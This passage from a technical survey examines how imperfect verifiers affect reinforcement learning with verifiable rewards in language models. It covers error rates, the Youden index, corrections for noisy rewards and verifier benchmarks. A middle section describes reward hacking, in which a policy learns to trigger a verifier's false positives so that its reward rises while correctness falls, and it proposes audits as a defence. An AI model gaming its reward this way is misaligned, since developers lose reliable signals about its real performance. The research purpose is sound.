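|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
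| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because of the standard deviation. On a question that the policy gets right 13% of the time, GRPO keeps 52% of its signal if all errors are false negatives, but only 23% if all are false positives. So when most answers are wrong, false positives should do more damage than false negatives at the same $J$, as they did in this experiment.

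The results support the prediction about direction better than the claim that noise affects only speed. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, though two passes through the data were too few to tell whether they would have. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more compute closes the gap, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The gap persisted even with many more responses per prompt. This is evidence against the practical advice to make up for a noisy verifier with more compute, but it does not refute the equation, because generating more responses per prompt is different from training for longer.

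The claim also fails in theory if training includes the optional penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model. Errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance sooner. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the trained model then settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, but still higher than the frozen copy's. Rad and colleagues reach a similar result for their equation.

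### Precision or J

Precision, unlike $J$, depends on the policy. For a verifier with recall $R$ and a policy that is right with probability $p$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,p}{R\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

The table uses the same verifier as before, with recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Share of answers correct | Precision | J | Signal left under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
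| 25% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

When one answer in twenty is correct, more than half of the rewarded answers are wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for programs that Qwen3-4B wrote for TACO, a set of programming problems. TACO's public unit tests rejected 87.9% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.88. Yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because only about 6% of all the programs were correct.

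Researchers disagree about which measure to optimise. Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate $J$ early, because no amount of compute will help if it is zero or less. They add that false positives are especially dangerous when $J$ is held fixed. Gupta and Joshi list the choice between precision and $J$ as an open disagreement, and cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) for the advice to put precision first. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye do not recommend this in the paper's current text, and they warn that their test of unequal error rates cannot isolate a trade-off between precision and recall.

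If errors are random, we can partly work out mathematically whether a strict or lenient verifier is better. Suppose a developer can choose between a strict verifier with an FPR of 1% and recall of 60%, and a lenient one with an FPR of 10% and recall of 95%.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Half of answers correct: precision | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Half of answers correct: signal left under GRPO | 0.64 | 0.85 |
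| One in twenty correct: precision | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| One in twenty correct: signal left under GRPO | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The lenient verifier is better on questions of medium difficulty, and the strict one is better on hard questions even though the strict verifier's $J$ is much lower. Dr. GRPO's updates scale with $J$ alone, but their noise grows with $\tilde\sigma$, so the signal-to-noise ratio on a given question is the same as in GRPO. $J$ is therefore a good guide to whether training will move in the right direction, but it doesn't reliably show which of two useful verifiers will lead to more learning on hard questions.

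### Errors that a whole group shares

The calculation so far uses one pair of error rates for every question, but a real verifier's error rates probably vary between questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on Qwen2.5 responses in which a rule-based verifier's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across the eight responses to a question. The correlation would be 0 if failures were independent and 1 if the verifier always failed on either all eight responses or none. At 0.53, eight responses give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones would (8 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.53).

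Errors shared across a group can do less harm than independent errors. Plesner and colleagues trained models to write short Python programs while flipping test results at random. When all the results in a group flip together, the group's advantages keep their size but reverse their sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times its clean value. This factor is again $J$, since both error rates equal $p$, but here the standard deviation adds no extra factor. With 10% of results flipped, Qwen3 8B reached a best validation score of 0.891 when whole groups flipped and 0.864 when single responses did, against 0.900 with no flips. GLM4 9B showed a similar gap. Each model had only one or two runs with single-response flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the direction makes sense. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, a shared flip accepts all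 of them and produces no update. Independent errors at an FPR of 5% accept at least one of the eight in 34% of such groups, and GRPO then strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

However, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time a question came up, while a rule-based verifier that cannot parse a reference answer fails on that question every time. Suppose a verifier rejects every correct answer to one question in ten and makes no other errors. Its FNR is 10% and its $J$ is 0.90 overall, but $J$ is 1 on nine-tenths of the questions and 0 on the rest, where more training will not help. If the verifier also accepts an occasional wrong answer to those remaining questions, its $J$ there is negative.

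The policy may still learn the skill from other questions, since they all update the same parameters. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. That gives an average $J$ of 0.4, which in theory should at worst slow learning.

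The 0.53 may also overstate how far the verifier itself departs from independence. Gupta and Joshi caution that shared difficulty could explain part of it. For instance, a verifier can wrongly reject only correct answers, and correct answers cluster on easy questions, so wrong rejections would cluster there even if they were independent of one another.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

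The $J$ argument fails more seriously when errors depend on the response. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects every wrong answer except those that contain a certain phrase, which it always accepts. If the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers at first, the FPR is 1% and $J$ is high, at 0.89. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.90 on average. Training therefore favours the phrase over correct answers. As the phrase spreads, the FPR climbs towards 100% and $J$ falls towards −0.10. Egashira and colleagues confirmed in controlled training runs that initial error rates do not predict the outcome when the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because the policy earns more reward by avoiding whatever triggers them.

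Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such training does damage. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so $J$ cannot be negative. Let $a$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. The share of correct responses is $a(1-q)$. In their idealised model of training, which follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, $a$ never falls. Correctness falls whenever

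$$a\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. For example, if a verifier accepts 50% of responses with 70% precision, 35% of all responses are both correct and accepted. If acceptance rises to 52% and precision drops to 66%, that share falls to 34.3%, even though the average reward has gone up.

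Two effects determine whether $q$ grows. First, accepted errors influence the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. Second, learning to avoid rejection can, as a side effect, either favor the accepted errors or hold them back. For example, if correct answers are tidier than rejected ones, training makes answers tidier, and if the accepted errors are the tidiest of all, they gain the most. In a simple simulated task, correctness improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

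The paper also includes a small experiment in which a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% answers that it rejects. If the model reproduced this mixture, the verifier's FPR would be 43% and $J$ would be 0.57, for which the random-error theory predicts steady improvement. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

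No one could have detected the problem from the training logs alone. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the logs would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only these logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. Such a guarantee requires some correctness labels from another source, which they call audits.

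Their correction computes the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. If the acceptance rate stays fixed, any probability that the accepted errors lose must go to correct answers, because the verifier accepts every correct answer. With every accepted response audited, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct, and with a quarter audited, 95.2% were.

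These results show that the mechanism works under favourable conditions. The experiment had one planted flaw, which the model could already exploit, and the audit labels were exact. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would also be expensive in a run with millions of them. However, a real policy might come across a flaw much less often at first, which would give developers more time to find it.

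### Correcting the gradient

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them without new labels. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction needs both error rates and replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.85 ≈ −0.06. The average reward is then exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the variance is higher. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, $J$ is 0.1, and the two rewards become +6 and −4.

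In GRPO, this replacement alone has no effect because the group scaling cancels it. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.7% on GSM8K without correction, 77.9% with correction, and 78.4% with clean rewards.

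In Dr. GRPO, the backward correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, so Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change of learning rate. It can restore the balance between the reward and the penalty for drift, but it cannot identify which rewards were wrong. In El Mansouri and colleagues' test with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% without correction and 71.0% with it, higher than the 65.7% it scored with perfect rewards. A better step size is a more likely explanation for this than recovered information.

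Developers also have to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the verifier's mistakes. With reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, correction then raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO. But a changed number may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes a policy makes. The gains are also hard to separate from chance. In one GRPO comparison, the version that corrects rewards but keeps the usual division scored 72.8%, against 76.5% with no correction. In theory these two are the same algorithm, so differences of nearly 4 points can apparently arise for reasons other than the correction.

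The forward correction needs only the FNR. It weights responses so that the average update has the same direction as with clean rewards. For example, an accepted response can get a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of −(1 − FNR). At an FNR of 10%, these weights are +0.10 and −0.90. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, and a wrong answer averages $-J$, whatever the FPR. So the update works by making wrong answers less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule-based verifier's rejections. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10%.

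Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they injected false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The forward correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even though they supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. The example of the rewarded phrase suggests that both would fail, because a single FPR for all wrong answers does not account for the one pattern that always earns a reward.

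### Learning only from rejections

If the FNR is zero, the forward weights are 0 for an accepted response and −1 for a rejected one, so the policy learns only from rejections. Xu, He and colleagues base their proposed method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), on the same idea. NOPO suits verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. A short list of unit tests is one example, because a failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass every test on the list.

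NOPO lowers the probability of each rejected response and leaves accepted ones alone. Its loss for a rejected response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The push fades as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference copy, so training does not keep suppressing failures that have already become rare. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If it accepts two of eight responses, the six rejected ones get a weight of 0.25. If it accepts none, the weight is zero, because the group offers no hint of where the probability should go instead.

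Xu, He and colleagues compared the methods by the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. GRPO beat NOPO only with the larger model on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where the model checked its own solutions without a reference answer. Of the answers it rejected, 97% were wrong, but it rejected only 9% of all wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from. Counting success within 16 attempts also favors varied answers, so a method that avoids reinforcing particular answers may do better on that measure than on a single attempt.

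Whether NOPO suits answer verification depends on which errors the verifier makes. Rule-based verifiers can reject correct answers in unusual forms, so NOPO would train a policy away from those answers. It fits a lenient model verifier better, provided that measurements confirm that the verifier's rejections are reliable. Even then, NOPO uses no information beyond the verifier's verdicts, so the limit that Moya and colleagues proved applies to it. NOPO does not directly reinforce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but lowering the probability of rejected answers can still raise the probability of those wrong answers as well as correct ones.

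## Precision and recall measured on ordinary model answers

Researchers usually measure a verifier's error rates by collecting answers written by language models, labeling each one right or wrong, and counting how often the verifier disagrees with the labels. The models that wrote the answers get no reward from the verifier, so they cannot learn its weaknesses. The error rates therefore show how well the verifier handles ordinary mistakes and ordinary differences in wording.

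### Three rule-based verifiers on four datasets

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets: MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They collected two responses to each question, 8,000 in all, from models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing its final answer with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with human labels.

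The first test used three rule-based verifiers to check answers from one policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 0.99 or higher in every case. The table gives recall.

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| math-verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

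Huang and colleagues summarise these results as an average recall of 86%, meaning that 14% of correct answers were rejected. That average is accurate only for the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers parse LaTeX and reject about half as many correct answers.

Recall also depends on the policy and the questions. Math-verify's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from the two policies that write long reasoning, lower than on answers from the weaker policies. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only strong models solve the hardest questions, and rules often fail on the answers to those. The rules had much lower recall outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, the three verifiers had recalls of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47, but their precision was still at least 0.98.

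### Small models on the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues then gave small language models only the answers that math-verify had not accepted, as a hybrid verifier would. They also tested the models on all of the policy's answers, alone and as a second stage after math-verify. General-Verifier is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained on Gemini 2.0's verdicts. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the four datasets.

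| Verifier | Rejected answers | All answers | All answers, math-verify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 / 0.44 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
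| General-Verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The figures in the first column are much lower than those in the second because the rejected answers are a harder set. The correct ones need a conversion or some algebra to match the reference, which lowers recall. There are also few of them, which lowers precision. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of correct answers, so that share was about 17%.

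From that share, we calculate that the untrained DeepSeek model accepted about 5% of the wrong answers in this set and General-Verifier about 2%, so their Youden indices are roughly 0.44 and 0.84. The untrained model's main weakness is therefore that it rejects half of the correct answers. Even in the full set, it rejects 24% of correct answers, many of which a string comparison would have settled. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models overthink straightforward cases. Running math-verify first solves most of this problem.

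The comparison between trained and untrained models is not quite fair, because Huang and colleagues gave the question to the trained verifiers but gave the untrained ones only the two answers. Without the question, there is less basis for treating 45° and π/4 as the same. This also affects the results for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which Huang and colleagues made by fine-tuning the untrained DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. On the rejected answers, precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but some of that gain may come from including the question.

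The last column matters most for a hybrid verifier. Math-verify alone rejects about 7% of correct answers. Adding General-Verifier reduces this to about 1% and hardly changes precision.

### An audit of 226,000 rejections

Xu and colleagues checked the rejections of another rule-based verifier, Prime Verifier. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged these again, and responses counted as correct only if both models accepted them. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct.

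Correct responses were rejected most often because the response or the reference answer contained natural language. The next most common cause was a formatting difference, such as a missing space, followed by a difference in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

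The abstract of *TinyV* describes this result as false negatives in over 38% of model-generated responses, but 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, must be much lower. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, and Prime Verifier accepted 774,000 of them. If nearly all the responses had a boxed answer, it rejected about 226,000, of which 38.5%, or about 87,000, were correct. If it was also right about all the responses it accepted, the false negative rate was about 87/(774 + 87), or 10%, in line with the 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues found.

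In Huang and colleagues' data, only about 17% of the rejections were mistaken. The two results are compatible because this share depends heavily on how often the policy is right. Suppose that rules reject 10% of correct answers and every wrong one. If 65% of a policy's answers are correct, the rules reject 6.5 correct answers and 35 wrong ones out of every 100, so 16% of rejections are mistakes. If 85% are correct, the share is 36%. As a policy improves, the share of rejections that are mistaken therefore grows, even if the rules are just as reliable.

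### How xVerify and CompassVerifier learn to judge

xVerify is a family of direct-verdict verifiers. To build it, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned 14 existing models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each one reads the question, the reference answer and the whole response, then outputs "correct" or "incorrect". It therefore has to find the final answer among intermediate results and abandoned attempts, but it does not depend on a separate program to extract the answer.

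The training data came from a pool of 191,600 responses that 19 models wrote to questions from 24 test sets. Chen and colleagues selected about 37,000 of these for training and had GPT-4o label each one twice, with two prompts. People then labelled the harder mathematical cases and those where the two labels differed. To teach the verifiers that the same answer can take many forms, the researchers added examples with three to five equivalent versions of a mathematical answer. They also renumbered the options in multiple-choice questions, added irrelevant options, and rephrased the sentence that states the final answer.

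The verifiers were tested on 6,468 responses to questions from seven test sets held out of training. The 0.5-billion-parameter version was 95.5% accurate, while a 3-billion-parameter version and GPT-4o each reached 96.2%. Math-verify scored 55.5%, but the test included sentiment labels and short text answers, which it was not designed to judge.

The smallest xVerify did worse on mathematics, where its accuracy was 91.9% but its F1 score was only 80.0%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and ignores correct rejections. When most answers are wrong, a verifier can be accurate overall and still misjudge many of the correct ones. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 87.9%, the same as GPT-4o.

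In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters as direct-verdict verifiers. The verifiers can return a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, and for faulty questions.

To find useful training examples, Liu and colleagues started with 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each response, and the researchers dropped those on which all three agreed as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest with several prompts, and the examples on which its verdicts were consistent went into the training set. People labelled those still in dispute, and most of the useful ones went into a test set, VerifierBench.

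Liu and colleagues added three kinds of generated training data. For the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in one to three equivalent forms, and a computer algebra program checked the results. For the second, experts recorded why models had misjudged 5,000 labelled examples, and the researchers grouped these reasons into more than 20 types and made new examples of each. For the third, they varied the prompt's wording and cut pieces out of long responses so that the verifier would not depend on one format. On VerifierBench, the first two kinds together raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

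### VerifierBench and the two VerifyBenches

VerifierBench contains 2,817 responses in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Liu and colleagues had every model judge them without writing out reasoning. CompassVerifier scored 85.0% with 3 billion parameters and 90.8% with 32 billion. GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%, the smallest xVerify 79.8%, Qwen3-8B 59.1% and Qwen2.5-7B 57.9%.

These scores are a poor guide to how often a verifier would be wrong in ordinary use, because VerifierBench includes only responses that models disagreed about. This selection especially disadvantages Qwen2.5-7B, because it was one of the three models whose disagreements decided which responses to keep. CompassVerifier has an advantage because it learned VerifierBench's marking conventions. For example, if a question asks for a simplified formula, VerifierBench counts an equivalent but unsimplified one as wrong.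 Another verifier could correctly recognise the equivalence, accept the answer and be marked wrong.

Accuracy also varied greatly between types of answer. The smallest xVerify judged 95.7% of multiple-choice answers correctly but only 60.8% of formulas, where its F1 was 22.0%. Formulas were hard even for the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier, which had been trained on them and had an F1 of 61.2%.

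Two research groups independently named their benchmarks VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, divided equally among numeric, expression, multiple-choice and text answers. Each question has one correct and one wrong response, labelled by people. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five large models split three to two, and only 291 of these responses are correct.

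| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 45.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Rejecting everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row shows the accuracy of rejecting every answer, which equals the share of wrong answers in each set. On the hard set, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o barely beat this baseline, and most of the other models scored below it. Yan and colleagues noticed while building the hard set that larger models tended to accept wrong answers. Math-verify was right on only 8.6% of text answers in the ordinary set, where rejecting all of them would have given 50%, so the scoring probably marked Math-verify wrong whenever it could not parse an answer.

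Many of the models' mistakes came from misreading what the question required. They rejected lists that had the right values in a different order, and expressions that were correct but not simplified. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the ordinary set fell from 92.0% to 74.4%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Experts labelled one QwQ-32B response to each question, and about 45% of the responses were correct. Each verifier received either the extracted answer or the full response, which averaged 4,553 tokens, and had an output limit of either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. All the verifiers received the prompt designed for xVerify.

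When given the full response and the longer output limit, Qwen3-14B was 91.1% accurate, xVerify-3B 89.4%, Qwen3-8B 84.4% and General-Verifier 79.0%. With a limit of 8 tokens, General-Verifier and the Qwen3 models gave no usable verdicts, because they write their reasoning first, while xVerify's accuracy hardly changed. xVerify was strict in mathematics, however, where the 3B version accepted only 57% of correct answers, compared with 95% across all of Huang and colleagues' test.

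The prompt alone can change a verifier's measured accuracy considerably. On VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. Liu and colleagues measured 78.5% for the same model with their own prompt. xVerify-8B scored 83.2% on the same set with its usual prompt, but could not follow the benchmark's prompt.

### Why General-Verifier looks strong in one study and weak in another

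General-Verifier was the best small verifier in Huang and colleagues' test. Aggarwal and colleagues reached a different conclusion in March 2026, when they tested verifiers on equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. For their test, Principia VerifyBench, they started with 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted only by math-verify and half only by o3. Two people labelled each answer, and the test consists of the 168 on which they agreed.

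| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.6% | 90.7% | 65.3% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that the specialised verifiers fall below 90%, mainly because of low recall, and they recommend a general-purpose model instead. However, the largest CompassVerifier is above 90%. The low-recall explanation fits the two smaller CompassVerifiers but not General-Verifier, whose recall is almost the same as Qwen3-4B's.

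General-Verifier's percentages are consistent with it accepting 69 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and rejecting 5 correct answers and 70 wrong ones. These add up to 158, so the other ten answers probably had no verdict that the researchers' code could read, and counted as disagreements. On the 158, General-Verifier agreed with people 88% of the time. Formatting problems could therefore explain much of its deficit against Qwen3-4B, and its tendency to accept wrong answers explains most of the rest. The test is also small, with only six answers separating Qwen3-4B from CompassVerifier-7B.

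General-Verifier's F1 was 88% here, and its average precision and recall in Huang and colleagues' test, on answers that rules had rejected, also give an F1 of 88%. F1 depends on the share of correct answers, which was much higher here, so false positive rates are a better way to compare its performance in the two tests. The table shows these rates, calculated from the published figures, and includes Li and colleagues' result with full responses.

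| Test of General-Verifier | Share correct | Recall | Precision | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, rejected answers | 17% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 45% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | 45% | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The rate for Li and colleagues' test is an upper estimate because some of the errors may be unreadable verdicts. Even so, recall is high in all three studies, and their results differ mainly in how many wrong answers General-Verifier accepts.

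The kind of wrong answer in each set probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Huang and colleagues' set contains only answers that math-verify had failed to accept. In Principia VerifyBench, math-verify's scores imply that it had accepted 88 of the 93 wrong answers. Most of these wrong answers were therefore close enough to the reference to pass the rules, and General-Verifier accepted at least nine of them. A hybrid verifier would not have sent the 88 answers to General-Verifier, because the rules would already have rewarded them. The 88 errors also mean that the near-perfect precision of rules in Huang and colleagues' test may not extend to complicated answers, although a sample chosen for disagreement cannot show how often rules go wrong on them.

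The form of an answer also affects how accurately a verifier can judge it. The reference answers in the mathematical training sets are mostly numbers and short expressions, whereas a matrix can have a single wrong entry and a piecewise function a single wrong boundary. A verifier has to compare every part to catch such an error, which may be too difficult for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

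In Li and colleagues' test, General-Verifier's accuracy in mathematics was only 68.8%, and the most likely cause is the input. Ma and colleagues built General-Verifier to compare a short extracted answer with the reference, but Li and colleagues gave it whole solutions thousands of tokens long, with another verifier's prompt. A long, confidently worded solution may have led the verifier to accept a wrong answer, or the verifier may have failed to identify which result was final.

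The source of the labels probably matters less. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels, while the other two groups used people's. If a verifier shares GPT-4o's mistakes, the test counts those mistakes as correct verdicts. This is a particular concern for xVerify, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels. General-Verifier was trained on Gemini's output, so it would benefit only where the two large models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's labels also agreed too closely with people's to explain most of the difference.

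Neither specialised nor general-purpose models were consistently better small verifiers in these tests. Qwen3-4B beat General-Verifier on mathematical objects, but xVerify-3B beat Qwen3-8B on Li and colleagues' questions, and the Qwen3 models did badly on VerifierBench, where they could not reason before giving a verdict. Developers choosing a verifier would learn more from testing candidates on a few hundred labelled answers from their own policy, with the prompt and output limit they intend to use, than from any of these rankings.

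### Answers from a policy in training

Even a test on a developer's own policy gradually goes out of date, because training changes the answers. Xu and colleagues trained two policies for 12 passes through 5,000 hard questions, using Prime Verifier to set the rewards. On average, about 20% of responses at each step were correct answers that the verifier had rejected. By the end, 46.7% of questions for one policy and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one such rejection. These cumulative figures show that the verifier kept failing on questions where it had not failed before. They could only go up, so they don't prove that it was becoming less reliable.

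False positives are harder to anticipate, because the policy can learn to produce them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot detect reward hacking. Its wrong answers come from models' attempts to solve the problems, and no model was rewarded for giving an empty or nonsensical answer.

A rare pattern is also likely to be missing from the test set. Suppose a policy produces an odd string once in 10,000 responses and the verifier always accepts it. A test of 2,000 responses would have an 82% chance of missing it. With the 8,192 responses per step that Huang and colleagues used in training, the string would appear about 80 times in the first 100 steps, even if the policy did not produce it more often. Each appearance would receive the full reward, so training could make the string more common, as with the rewarded phrase in the earlier example, and the precision measured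 at the start would no longer hold.

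## Agreement with human experts

A verifier's measured error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. People usually decide the final labels, but studies differ in whom they ask, how many people label each answer and what those people see beforehand.

### How people label answers

In the most common arrangement, two people judge each answer and a third is called in if they disagree. Yan and colleagues did this for their benchmark, and Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did it in *SCI-Verifier* for answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Li and colleagues had two annotators and a reviewer look at each answer, and settled difficult cases by discussion with the team that wrote the labelling rules. Two annotators then cross-checked 800 of the answers, with agreement scores from 0.88 to 0.92.

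Zheng and colleagues limited their final test to answers on which their experts fully agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also excludes answers that experts find debatable.

A labeller who sees the verifier's verdict first may just accept it, especially if the answer is a long formula, which would inflate the measured agreement. Careful studies therefore hide the verdict. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, a 2026 medical study, hid the judge's reasoning as well.

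Studies differ in whom they count as experts. Zheng and colleagues required a bachelor's degree or higher, while Li and colleagues recruited specialists in each of their four subjects. A general annotator can tell that 45° equals π/4, but deciding whether two names refer to the same chemical, or whether two diagnoses differ in a way that matters, takes knowledge of the subject.

### Cohen's kappa

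If most answers are correct, two judges who accept nearly everything will usually agree, even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$
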